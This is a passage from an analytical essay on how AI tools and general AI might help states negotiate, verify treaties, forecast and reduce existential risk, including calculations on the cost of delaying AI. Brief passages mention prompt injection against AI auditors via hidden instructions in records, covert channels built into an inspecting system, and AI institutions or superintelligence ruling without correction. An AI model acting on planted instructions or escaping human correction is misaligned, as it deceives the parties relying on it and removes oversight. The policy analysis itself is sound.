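*Choose Your Agent* (2026) gives more direct evidence that AI can increase the total benefit of a deal. Groups of people traded with help from an AI assistant, and offers written with its help produced more joint gain than offers people wrote alone. But in the games where the assistant could negotiate for its user, people who never used it gained more on average than those who did, because they benefited from other people's better offers. If the same happened among states, some could free-ride on others' use of the tools.

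People may also treat an AI negotiator worse than a human one. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players presented as AI earned about 12 pence less per round, even in agreements that included all three players.

These experiments show that AI can often find a bargain when one exists, and can raise its value. None tested a negotiation in which one party would rather have no agreement.

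### An inspector that forgets

Inspectors can reassure a government that fears the other side is cheating, but they can also spy. Forethought therefore proposes an AI auditor that both sides hire together to answer questions they agree on in advance. The auditor would read all the relevant data, request anything that seems to be missing, and report its answers along with how confident it is that nobody misled it. Its operators would then delete the data.

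Vaintrob describes a version for states. Suppose a country wants to prove that it is not using its computers for a purpose that a treaty forbids, without revealing what it does use them for. The rival country sends an AI system that it trusts. The system examines everything, reports to its owner only whether the country is complying, and is then reset to how it was before the inspection. This would do for computer records roughly what the zero-knowledge test does for warheads.

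A single yes-or-no answer reveals little, but twenty well-chosen questions are enough to pick out one place from a million, so the host would need to limit the questions strictly. It would also need proof that the system had retained nothing and that its makers had not built in a hidden way to send information home. The rival would worry about forged records, or about hidden instructions in the records that told the auditor to approve them. The auditor would therefore have to resist the prompt injection that worked on AI negotiators.

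This tool is only a design so far and has not been demonstrated. Forethought calls it one of the harder tools to build, because the most useful versions need extremely high reliability. Forethought suggests starting with legal and financial audits and supply-chain checks, where a mistake would do less damage.

Satellite monitoring is closer to current practice. In *Inspections Without Inspectors* (2025), a report for the Federation of American Scientists, Igor Morić and Matt Korda propose that nuclear states replace some site visits with remote monitoring. For example, a country might open the hatch of a chosen missile silo as a satellite passed overhead, and AI would help analysts search the images. Because no foreign inspector would enter a base, this might answer Russia's objection to visits during the war in Ukraine.

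Unlike New START's inspectors, a satellite cannot count the warheads under a missile's nose cone. The host country must also agree to open the hatch, so the scheme still needs both governments to want a limit.

### How much detection is enough

A short calculation shows when better monitoring can rescue a deal. Suppose an agreement is worth 10 to each side if both keep it. A side loses 30 if the other cheats undetected, and neither gains nor loses if it catches the cheating in time. If q is the chance that the other side cheats and d is the chance of detecting it, then signing is worth

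10(1 − q) − 30q(1 − d).

A government that puts the chance of cheating at 0.4 gets 6 from the first term. Without detection, it expects to lose 12, so signing is worth −6 and it should refuse. If AI raises detection to 80 per cent, the expected loss falls to 2.4 and signing is worth 3.6. Signing breaks even at 50 per cent detection.

| What the government expects | No detection | 50% detection | 80% detection | Perfect detection |
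|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other side cheats with probability 0.1 | 6 | 7.5 | 8.4 | 9 |
| Other side cheats with probability 0.4 | −6 | 0 | 3.6 | 6 |
| Other side cheats with probability 0.7 | −18 | −7.5 | −1.2 | 3 |
| Probability 0.4, but the deal costs this side 5 even if the other side keeps it | −15 | −9 | −5.4 | −3 |

The last row describes a government that prefers no deal even to one that everyone keeps. Perfect detection would remove its losses from cheating, but no detection rate can make the deal's value to it positive. For example, if Washington thinks any limit that leaves out China would harm it, perfect monitoring of Russian missiles will not change that.

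When both sides do want the deal, the benefit may be larger than the table shows, because monitoring also deters cheating. Suppose cheating gains 30 if undetected and nothing if caught, while keeping the deal is worth 10. If the detection rate is above two thirds, cheating yields less than 10 on average, so a rational partner would stop, and the value of the agreement would approach the full 10.

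False alarms lower this value. If the monitor also flags an honest partner one time in five, and each flag ends the deal, the value at 80 per cent detection falls from 3.6 to 2.4.

### Forecasts that both sides believe

Governments sometimes fail to agree because they expect different outcomes. In Fearon's example, two states dispute a territory worth 1, and war would cost each of them 0.1. Suppose the first state thinks it has a 0.8 chance of winning, while the second thinks that chance is 0.5. The first will insist on at least 0.7 of the territory and the second will concede at most 0.6, so they cannot settle. If both accepted the same forecast, they could settle.

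Forethought hopes that AI forecasters with a good public track record could bring people's expectations closer together. Its *Design sketches* (2026) describes AI that would let people ask about the future as easily as they now search the web, and get answers as good as a superforecaster's.

By late 2025, language models were not far behind superforecasters. ForecastBench, a continuing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. In October 2025, after an adjustment for difficulty, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best language model scored 0.101. The institute projected that models would catch up around the end of 2026, give or take about a year.

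Even a very accurate forecaster cannot account for information that a government hides. If the first state is confident because it has a secret weapon, a forecast based on public information will leave the weapon out, and the state may lose its advantage by revealing it.

Officials also have to pay attention to warnings, and most governments were slow to act on those about COVID-19 from services such as BlueDot. In a 2022 study, Laura Resnick Samotin, Jeffrey Friedman and Michael Horowitz interviewed American national security professionals to learn why intelligence agencies had made so little use of crowd forecasts, which are often more accurate than traditional analysis. The main obstacles they found were bureaucratic politics, decision-makers' low interest in probabilities, and ignorance of what the forecasts could do. Greater accuracy would help with the third obstacle at most.

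AI might still do better than a prediction market because officials can question it. Vaintrob points out that it can explain a problem in terms of what a particular politician cares about, such as keeping schools open during a pandemic. She would also rather improve the systems people already use than hope they will visit a new one. Both ideas are plausible, but they concern how officials use advice, which the accuracy tests do not measure.

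### Whether the people who block agreements would use the tools

Vaintrob says she is "quite worried about adoption." Foreign ministries have much less commercial reason than companies to buy a tool that negotiates faster. Forethought expects diplomats to adopt these tools more slowly than businesses, and says that tools that need a lot of computing power may by default favour the wealthy. It recommends building trust early through open development and public tests, starting with low-stakes uses, and using government or charitable money where the market will not pay.

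That answer suits governments that want an agreement but find it hard to reach one. In the talks on the Pandemic Agreement's annex, for example, many countries are bargaining over many linked terms, and most of them say they want a result. A government that wants the talks to fail has no reason to send an honest delegate. Saudi Arabia's opposition to a fossil fuel phase-out at Antalya did not come from the lack of a better draft.

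AI tools can sometimes help willing governments make progress without the unwilling ones, though. Forethought suggests that AI could search a large range of possible agreements and examine how different coalitions would react to each. If a system could find terms for another hazard that work like the Montreal Protocol's restrictions on trade with non-members, and enough countries joined at the start to make the penalty work, the blockers would not need to adopt anything. A core of governments would still have to be willing to accept the burden of going first.

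### Cartels, coups and extortion

Tools that help people cooperate also help them cooperate against others. Companies that secretly fix prices are each tempted to undercut the rest, and a confidential auditor would solve this commitment problem for them as well as it would for two nuclear powers. People who plot a coup cannot safely ask who else might join, but a private AI matchmaker could ask for them. Forethought lists price-fixing, crime rings, coups and collusion between AI companies as dangers. An agreement by AI companies to slow down would use the same tools as an agreement to cheat their customers, which is partly why antitrust law obstructs both.

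The paper gives several replies to the concern about misuse. Better coordination would bring very large benefits and help the rest of society organise against abuse. The paper also suggests that someone will develop these tools anyway, so careful people should start early and influence which versions spread. Some versions, such as mediation that everyone can watch, seem hard to misuse. But the paper leaves open whether the tools would do more good than harm.

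The claim that someone will build these tools anyway is a good reason to influence their design, but a weaker reason to speed up their development. Forethought expects businesses to adopt them before governments do, so faster development could give cartels a head start of several years over regulators. But Forethought also notes that small groups with clear interests already find it fairly easy to organise, so large, scattered groups such as voters might gain the most if coordination became easy for everyone. Which effect is bigger probably depends on who gets the tools first, which supports public spending on the versions that regulators and citizens would use.

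Software for analysing rules has the same double use. Forethought imagines a tool that reads a constitution or a treaty, predicts how people will exploit it and suggests safer wording. This could help design institutions such as Ord's chamber for future generations. The same analysis would show an aspiring autocrat which weaknesses to exploit, so Forethought wants such software to be widely available and open to inspection.

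Commitment tools pose a different danger because they make threats credible as well as promises. Suppose one state demands 20 from another and threatens to do 50 of damage if it refuses, though carrying out the threat would lose the threatening state 15. The victim can normally ignore this, because once it has refused, the threatening state would only lose by going ahead. But if an automatic system is certain to carry out the threat after a refusal, the victim does better to give up 20 than to lose 50. Forethought warns that states could race to be the first to bind themselves in this way.

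An arbiter that enforced only promises signed by both sides would not help an extortionist, but a state could still build its own device to threaten its neighbours without anyone's signature. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt offer no specific remedy for this, and they add that people might use such tools to bind themselves to choices they are not yet wise enough to make.

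## The claim that general AI would deliver safety

Mediators, forecasters and treaty monitors would help governments do their own work better. Some people who build AI expect much more from general AI, a system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. In *The Intelligence Age* (2024), Sam Altman predicted that "fixing the climate, establishing a space colony, and the discovery of all of physics" would eventually become commonplace. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, long described his company's mission as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. Even in his September essay calling for slower progress, Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within ten years and "usher in a renaissance of democracy and freedom".

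General AI could make the world safer in three different ways, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. It might invent something that removes a hazard without anyone having to cooperate. It might let rival states make agreements that they cannot check or keep today. Or it might govern in people's place.

### Inventing what is missing

In a 2025 interview with *Wired*, Hassabis gave the example of water. Desalination plants can already make seawater drinkable, but they use a lot of energy. If AI helped engineers build cheap fusion power stations to run them, countries that share a river would have much less to fight over. The invention would remove the conflict over water, so nobody would have to settle it.

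Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), reasons similarly about disease. A single-dose malaria vaccine would be much easier to distribute than drugs that people need each time they fall ill. Scientists might also use gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population, to wipe out the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Amodei points out that this would take only a few central actions instead of a campaign to treat millions of people. But mosquitoes cross borders, so a country that released modified ones would also be deciding for its neighbours. A gene drive would therefore need consent from more governments than a vaccination campaign, though it would need far fewer health workers.

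Amodei admits that society, as well as technology, limits progress on climate change. He still expects AI to make cutting emissions so much cheaper that many objections would no longer matter. Saudi Arabia would object more strongly, since cheap clean energy makes its oil worth less, but it could not stop its customers from switching.

A richer world could also pay oil producers to give up their opposition. Oil exports earn Saudi Arabia a little over $200 billion a year, about 0.2 per cent of world output. Other governments could already afford to replace that income, so a lack of wealth does not prevent such a deal. Those governments would have to agree on who pays, and Saudi Arabia would have to believe that the payments would continue once it had closed its wells.

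Nuclear weapons are different because governments keep them to threaten harm. AI might help one country build a much better missile shield, but its rivals would object, as Russia and China already do to the American "Golden Dome".

Similarly, Amodei expects AI to improve health and reduce poverty, but sees "no strong reason to believe AI will preferentially or structurally advance democracy and peace". AI can help both sides of a conflict, and he adds that better propaganda and surveillance would be especially useful to autocrats. He therefore thinks people would have to fight for the renaissance of democracy he wrote about in September.

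### What limits the returns to intelligence

Amodei's essay describes "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He then asks how much being smarter would help with a given task, since hiring more pilots doesn't help an air force that has run out of planes. A bottleneck is defined by the same question of how much the next unit of capability would help.

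He names five things that can limit what intelligence achieves. The last column of the table applies each one to a hazard.

| Limit | Amodei's example | Example from a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Experiments on cells and animals take time | Side effects of a vaccine can take weeks to appear |
| Missing data | Physicists cannot choose between theories without more results from accelerators | In January 2020 nobody knew how often people without symptoms spread COVID-19 |
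| Complexity | Chaotic systems are almost impossible to predict far ahead | A small error can turn a crisis between nuclear powers into a war |
| People and institutions | Regulation and misplaced fears have held back nuclear power | The US Senate refused to ratify the test ban |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Radio waves fade quickly in seawater, which helps submarines hide |

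Only one of these limits is a matter of governance. More intelligence can therefore fail to reduce a hazard even when every government cooperates, because a trial takes time or nobody has the data.

Amodei expects the limits to weaken over time. AI might build instruments that collect the missing data, or develop laboratory methods that replace slow experiments on animals. He expects better-than-human intelligence to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10.

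Amodei has since written more about how institutions could slow this down. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he notes that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to pass through the American or European regulatory process. Suppose researchers now need five years to find a drug and AI cuts this to one. If approval still takes seven and a half years, patients wait eight and a half years instead of twelve and a half, about a third less. Amodei fears that a flood of new drugs would overload the regulators. He wants them to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI models in place of some animal tests or some of the patients in a trial's control group.

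The safeguards against biological weapons at Amodei's own company, Anthropic, are another example. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) describes software that detects and blocks answers that would help someone make such a weapon. This software accounts for nearly 5 per cent of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models, and Amodei worries that companies will remove such safeguards to save money. The safeguard already exists, but nothing obliges every company to use it.

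### How long institutions take to adopt AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect institutions to slow AI down for much longer than Amodei does. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish three stages: inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products and change how they work. Faster invention does little to speed up the later stages. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity, because owners had to replace one large steam engine with many small motors and rearrange the building around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects on the economy and society to take decades too, especially where mistakes could kill people.

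People sometimes adopt new technology quickly. Pakistani families bought solar panels in large numbers as soon as the panels saved them money, and governments gave people COVID-19 vaccines within a year. AI may also be easier to adopt than electric motors were. Amodei imagines a system that takes instructions and completes tasks like a remote employee, and a company can hire a remote employee without rebuilding its offices.

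However, a legislature acts slowly partly because it has to hear objections and win over a majority, not just because it has too few staff. Amodei himself thinks governments often have good reason to move slowly, since they hold grave powers they should not use in haste.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest for measures that need a public decision, and weaker for anything people can simply buy.

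### Defences that rivals could check

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues that advanced AI could give rival states a form of security they have never had. In *Coercive Cooperation*, he imagines AI systems that design defensive weapons, help produce them in huge numbers, and let each side verify that the other's weapons are suited only to defence. This builds on Robert Jervis's argument that states have less to fear from one another when defence is easier than attack and they can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

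Drexler presents the choice between defence and domination as a game between two powers. If both settle for defence, each gets 95. If only one seeks domination, it gets 100 and the other loses 100. If both seek domination, each might gain or lose 100. Drexler thinks that informed, rational states with confidence in each other would choose defence, but that states don't consider it because they assume it is technically impossible.

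Much depends on that confidence. If each side has an even chance of winning an arms race, its expected payoff from one is 0. A state then does better by seeking domination whatever its rival does, because it gets 100 instead of 95 if the rival cooperates, and 0 instead of −100 if the rival does not. This is another prisoner's dilemma, but the temptation to cheat is unusually small. If a state that detects cheating responds by racing too, cheating is worthwhile only when the chance of detection is below 5 per cent. Good defences would also reduce the payoff from successful cheating. If they cut it from 100 to 90, a state would have no reason to cheat even in secret.

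The numbers are Drexler's own, and he admits that a gap of only five points may undervalue "reclaiming sacred national soil". A government that hopes to take territory by force would lose that chance in a world where defence always wins, so it may reject Drexler's proposal even if it understands it fully.

Drexler expects resistance, and names institutional inertia and distrust among the obstacles. He thinks a state that sees the advantages should put pressure on one that does not, mostly by warning it that a continued arms race could destroy both. If the rival understands that the defences would work and still refuses, he takes this as a sign of hostile intent. But the rival might reasonably doubt defences designed by another country's AI, or suspect that the verification system was there to spy on it.

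Others doubt that AI can always make defence easier than attack. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda for MIRI, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against. Amodei agrees that attackers have the advantage in biology, because a pathogen spreads by itself while people have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment.

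Drexler answers that "advanced AI resources, properly positioned, can thwart anything". For example, he says AI could monitor all gene synthesis and stop anyone from making a pandemic virus. But somebody would have to allow this monitoring in every laboratory, and most governments do not yet require companies to screen the DNA they sell. Drexler also concedes that intervention on this scale raises "dystopian prospects", and he expects AI to be part of the solution to that too.

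### Agreements that later governments could not break

A treaty works only if later governments uphold it. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that general AI could change this, because institutions run by AI could pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

Part of the argument is that an AI system can store its goals digitally in several places and regularly compare the copies. Suppose there are five copies, and in a given year each has a one-in-a-million chance of an error at a particular point in the file. If the errors are independent, the chance that three or more copies are wrong at that point is about 1 in 100 quadrillion. If at least three are right, the system can repair the others. Human institutions have no such protection, since each generation of officials understands the founding documents a little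 differently.

An institution could preserve an exact copy of a text and still not know how to apply it to something its writers never imagined. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest also storing complete copies of the AI systems that originally understood the goals. Centuries later, the institution could restart one and ask for its judgement. If the AI systems in use had drifted from the stored version, the institution could replace them.

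An institution with its own forces that enforced a limit on warheads could solve the commitment problem between the United States and China, because a later shift in power between them would matter much less.

The plan assumes that engineers have learned to build AI that reliably pursues the goals people give it. According to Finnveden and his co-authors, most of the world's economic and military powers would also have to agree to create the institution and give it the means to defend itself. Governments that could agree on that would already have solved most of the problem.

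Governments might be less willing to sign a permanent treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice, and the test-ban treaty would allow withdrawal on six months' notice. Such clauses weaken a treaty, but they also limit what a government risks by signing. A government that could never leave would need to be much more confident about the terms, including how they would apply to weapons and rivals that do not exist yet.

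### Superintelligence in place of governance

Bostrom made a more radical argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI that far exceeds human abilities. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, explains that the argument depends on the order in which dangerous technologies arrive. If superintelligence arrives after the others, people must survive those technologies and then its arrival. If it arrives first and goes well, it can protect people from the rest.

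Ord's estimates give a rough idea of how much it matters whether superintelligence arrives before other dangerous technologies. By McAleese's calculation, Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and for other or unforeseen human-made hazards come to about 8 per cent this century, while the figure for AI is 10 per cent. Facing both risks in turn gives a total of about 17 per cent (1 − 0.92 × 0.90), compared with 10 per cent if superintelligence comes first and removes the other risks. But hurrying leaves less time to make AI safe, and if that raised the risk from AI to 17 per cent, the advantage would disappear. McAleese prefers to slow down the other dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, although he admits that this may require coordination that is hard to achieve.

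The calculation assumes that a well-behaved superintelligence would remove every other hazard. McAleese says this follows from the definition of superintelligence, since it would be powerful enough to do so. But having the power to remove a hazard doesn't give it permission to. A superintelligence that did what governments asked would leave nuclear weapons in place for as long as those governments wanted to keep them, and if it dismantled the weapons against their wishes, it would be ruling over them.

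Rule by AI could itself become a dystopia with no way out, which Ord counts as an existential catastrophe. The methods that Finnveden et al. describe would preserve bad goals as well as good ones. An institution that nobody can remove might keep other risks low for a very long time, but nobody could correct its mistakes.

A supporter could reply that a danger people face once is better than one that never ends. Ord's estimates for all hazards other than AI come to roughly 9 per cent for this century. If the risk stayed at that level, the chance of surviving ten centuries would be only about 39 per cent, and a single 10 per cent chance of permanent tyranny would seem preferable. The reply is sound only if people must choose between these two risks. They may find a less drastic way to lower the risk, or wait until they know how to build an AI ruler that is much less likely to go wrong.

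Someone would also have to put the system in charge. In 2024 Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in AI, use it to achieve military superiority, and offer other countries a share in AI's benefits if they support the coalition. This would keep people in control but would still impose terms on rivals. Barnett and Scher examine a version in which the United States alone takes control of AI development worldwide. They judge that this carries a high risk of war, loss of control of the AI, and a harmful permanent regime. China would have strong reason to resist before the American lead became too large.

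By 2026 Amodei was describing the dangers of such power in more detail. He warns that one country with far better AI could establish "a global totalitarian dictatorship". He worries most about China, but he also thinks democratic governments could turn AI weapons and surveillance on their own citizens, because these tools need so few people to operate. He also lists AI companies as a threat, which he acknowledges is awkward to say as the head of one. His later plan for a coalition would let each member keep full authority over its own affairs, which makes tyranny less likely but also leaves each government free to refuse.

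### What a ten-year delay would cost

How much safety general AI would bring affects how quickly people should build it. Let r be the yearly existential risk from hazards other than AI, f the share of that risk that AI would remove, and D the number of years of delay. The delay then adds about r × f × D of existential risk that AI would have removed.

Ord estimates the existential risk this century at 0.1 per cent from nuclear war, 0.1 per cent from climate change, 0.01 per cent from natural pandemics and 3.3 per cent from engineered pandemics. These add up to about 3.5 per cent a century, or 0.035 per cent a year. Delaying AI by ten years would add about 0.18 percentage points of risk if AI would remove half of this annual risk, and about 0.035 points if it would remove only a tenth.

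| Hazards included | Risk per century | Cost of ten years' delay if f = 0.5 | Cost if f = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war, climate change and natural pandemics | 0.21% | 0.01 points | 0.002 points |
| The same, plus engineered pandemics | 3.5% | 0.18 points | 0.035 points |
| The same, plus Ord's allowance for other and unforeseen human-made hazards | 8.9% | 0.44 points | 0.09 points |

The argument from governance concerns f in this calculation. If political obstacles would keep people from using what AI invents, f is small and they lose little by waiting.

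Engineered pandemics make up 94 per cent of the risk in the second row, so f depends almost entirely on how AI would affect that risk. Better vaccines and screening software would raise f. But general AI could also help more people make a dangerous virus. If that effect were larger, f would be negative, and delaying general AI would make people safer from pandemics as well as from AI.

Slow adoption does not by itself reduce the protection lost by delaying general AI. Suppose institutions need 15 years to put AI's protective inventions to use. The protection would start in year 15 if general AI arrived today and in year 25 if it arrived ten years later, so the delay would leave people unprotected for ten extra years. But if regulators used the delay to prepare and cut the 15 years to nine, protection would start in year 19, only four years later than without the delay.

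The other side of the comparison is the risk from AI itself, which Ord puts at 10 per cent. In an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, he based this figure on about a 50 per cent chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20 per cent chance that they then lose control of their future. With f at 0.5, a ten-year delay would do more good than harm if it cut the risk from AI from 10 per cent to just under 9.82 per cent.

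McAleese expects a delay to achieve far more than that. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research would cut this by about one percentage point. A ten-year delay would therefore lower the risk by ten points, more than fifty times the downside of waiting. If research reduced the risk only a tenth as fast as he thinks, ten years would still lower it by one point, and delay would still be clearly better.

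The value of f could change the answer only if delay did almost nothing for AI safety. Suppose ten years of research cut the risk from AI by 0.1 points. Delay would then make people less safe overall if AI would remove half of the other risks, but safer if it would remove a tenth of them.

### Where a defender of speed could disagree

Ord's figures are one author's judgements from 2020, and a defender of speed could argue that r is too low, but r would have to be very high to reverse the result. Wiblin and colleagues report in the same interview notes that Ord thinks war between great powers adds more than one percentage point of existential risk over the next century, much more than his figure for nuclear war alone. Part of that risk comes through other hazards, including AI, so adding it to the table would count some of it twice. The danger from engineered pandemics may also grow as biotechnology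 becomes cheaper. But if a year of safety research cut the risk from AI by 0.1 percentage points and f were 0.5, speed would be better only if the other hazards posed a risk above 0.2 per cent a year. That is about 18 per cent a century, more than five times the 3.5 per cent used above.

Someone who expects AI to take over from human governments would set f close to 1. Ten years of delay would then add about 0.35 points of risk, or 0.9 counting all the hazards in the table. Both are still less than the risk that delay would remove at a tenth of McAleese's rate.

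The weakest assumption is probably that delay makes AI safer. If careful developers stop while careless ones continue, general AI may arrive just as soon, but from the careless ones. McAleese adds that computer chips get cheaper during a delay. After ten years, many small groups might be able to afford a system that only a few large companies can build today, and inspectors would find them harder to monitor. Amodei rejects the idea of a fixed probability of disaster because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. A delay in which nobody did the safety research would postpone the danger without reducing it.

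The calculation also counts only existential risk. About 60 million people die each year. If general AI would prevent even one death in ten, a ten-year delay would result in about 60 million more deaths.

Bostrom gives such losses far more weight in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which considers only the interests of people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die, because everyone now living will die without great advances in medicine. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would raise that to 1,400. Building it would then give them more expected years of life than never building it, unless the chance that it killed everyone was above 97 per cent.

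That comparison is with never building superintelligence, and waiting a few years to make it safer can still be worthwhile. It also gives no weight to future generations, whose loss is the main reason Ord cares about existential risk. Someone who counts them would accept a much longer delay.

Under many of the assumptions he tries, Bostrom finds it best to reach the capability for superintelligence quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. During the pause, developers could study a nearly finished system directly, so each month of safety work might achieve more. But they would have to hold the system back while their rivals caught up, just when using it would bring the greatest advantage.
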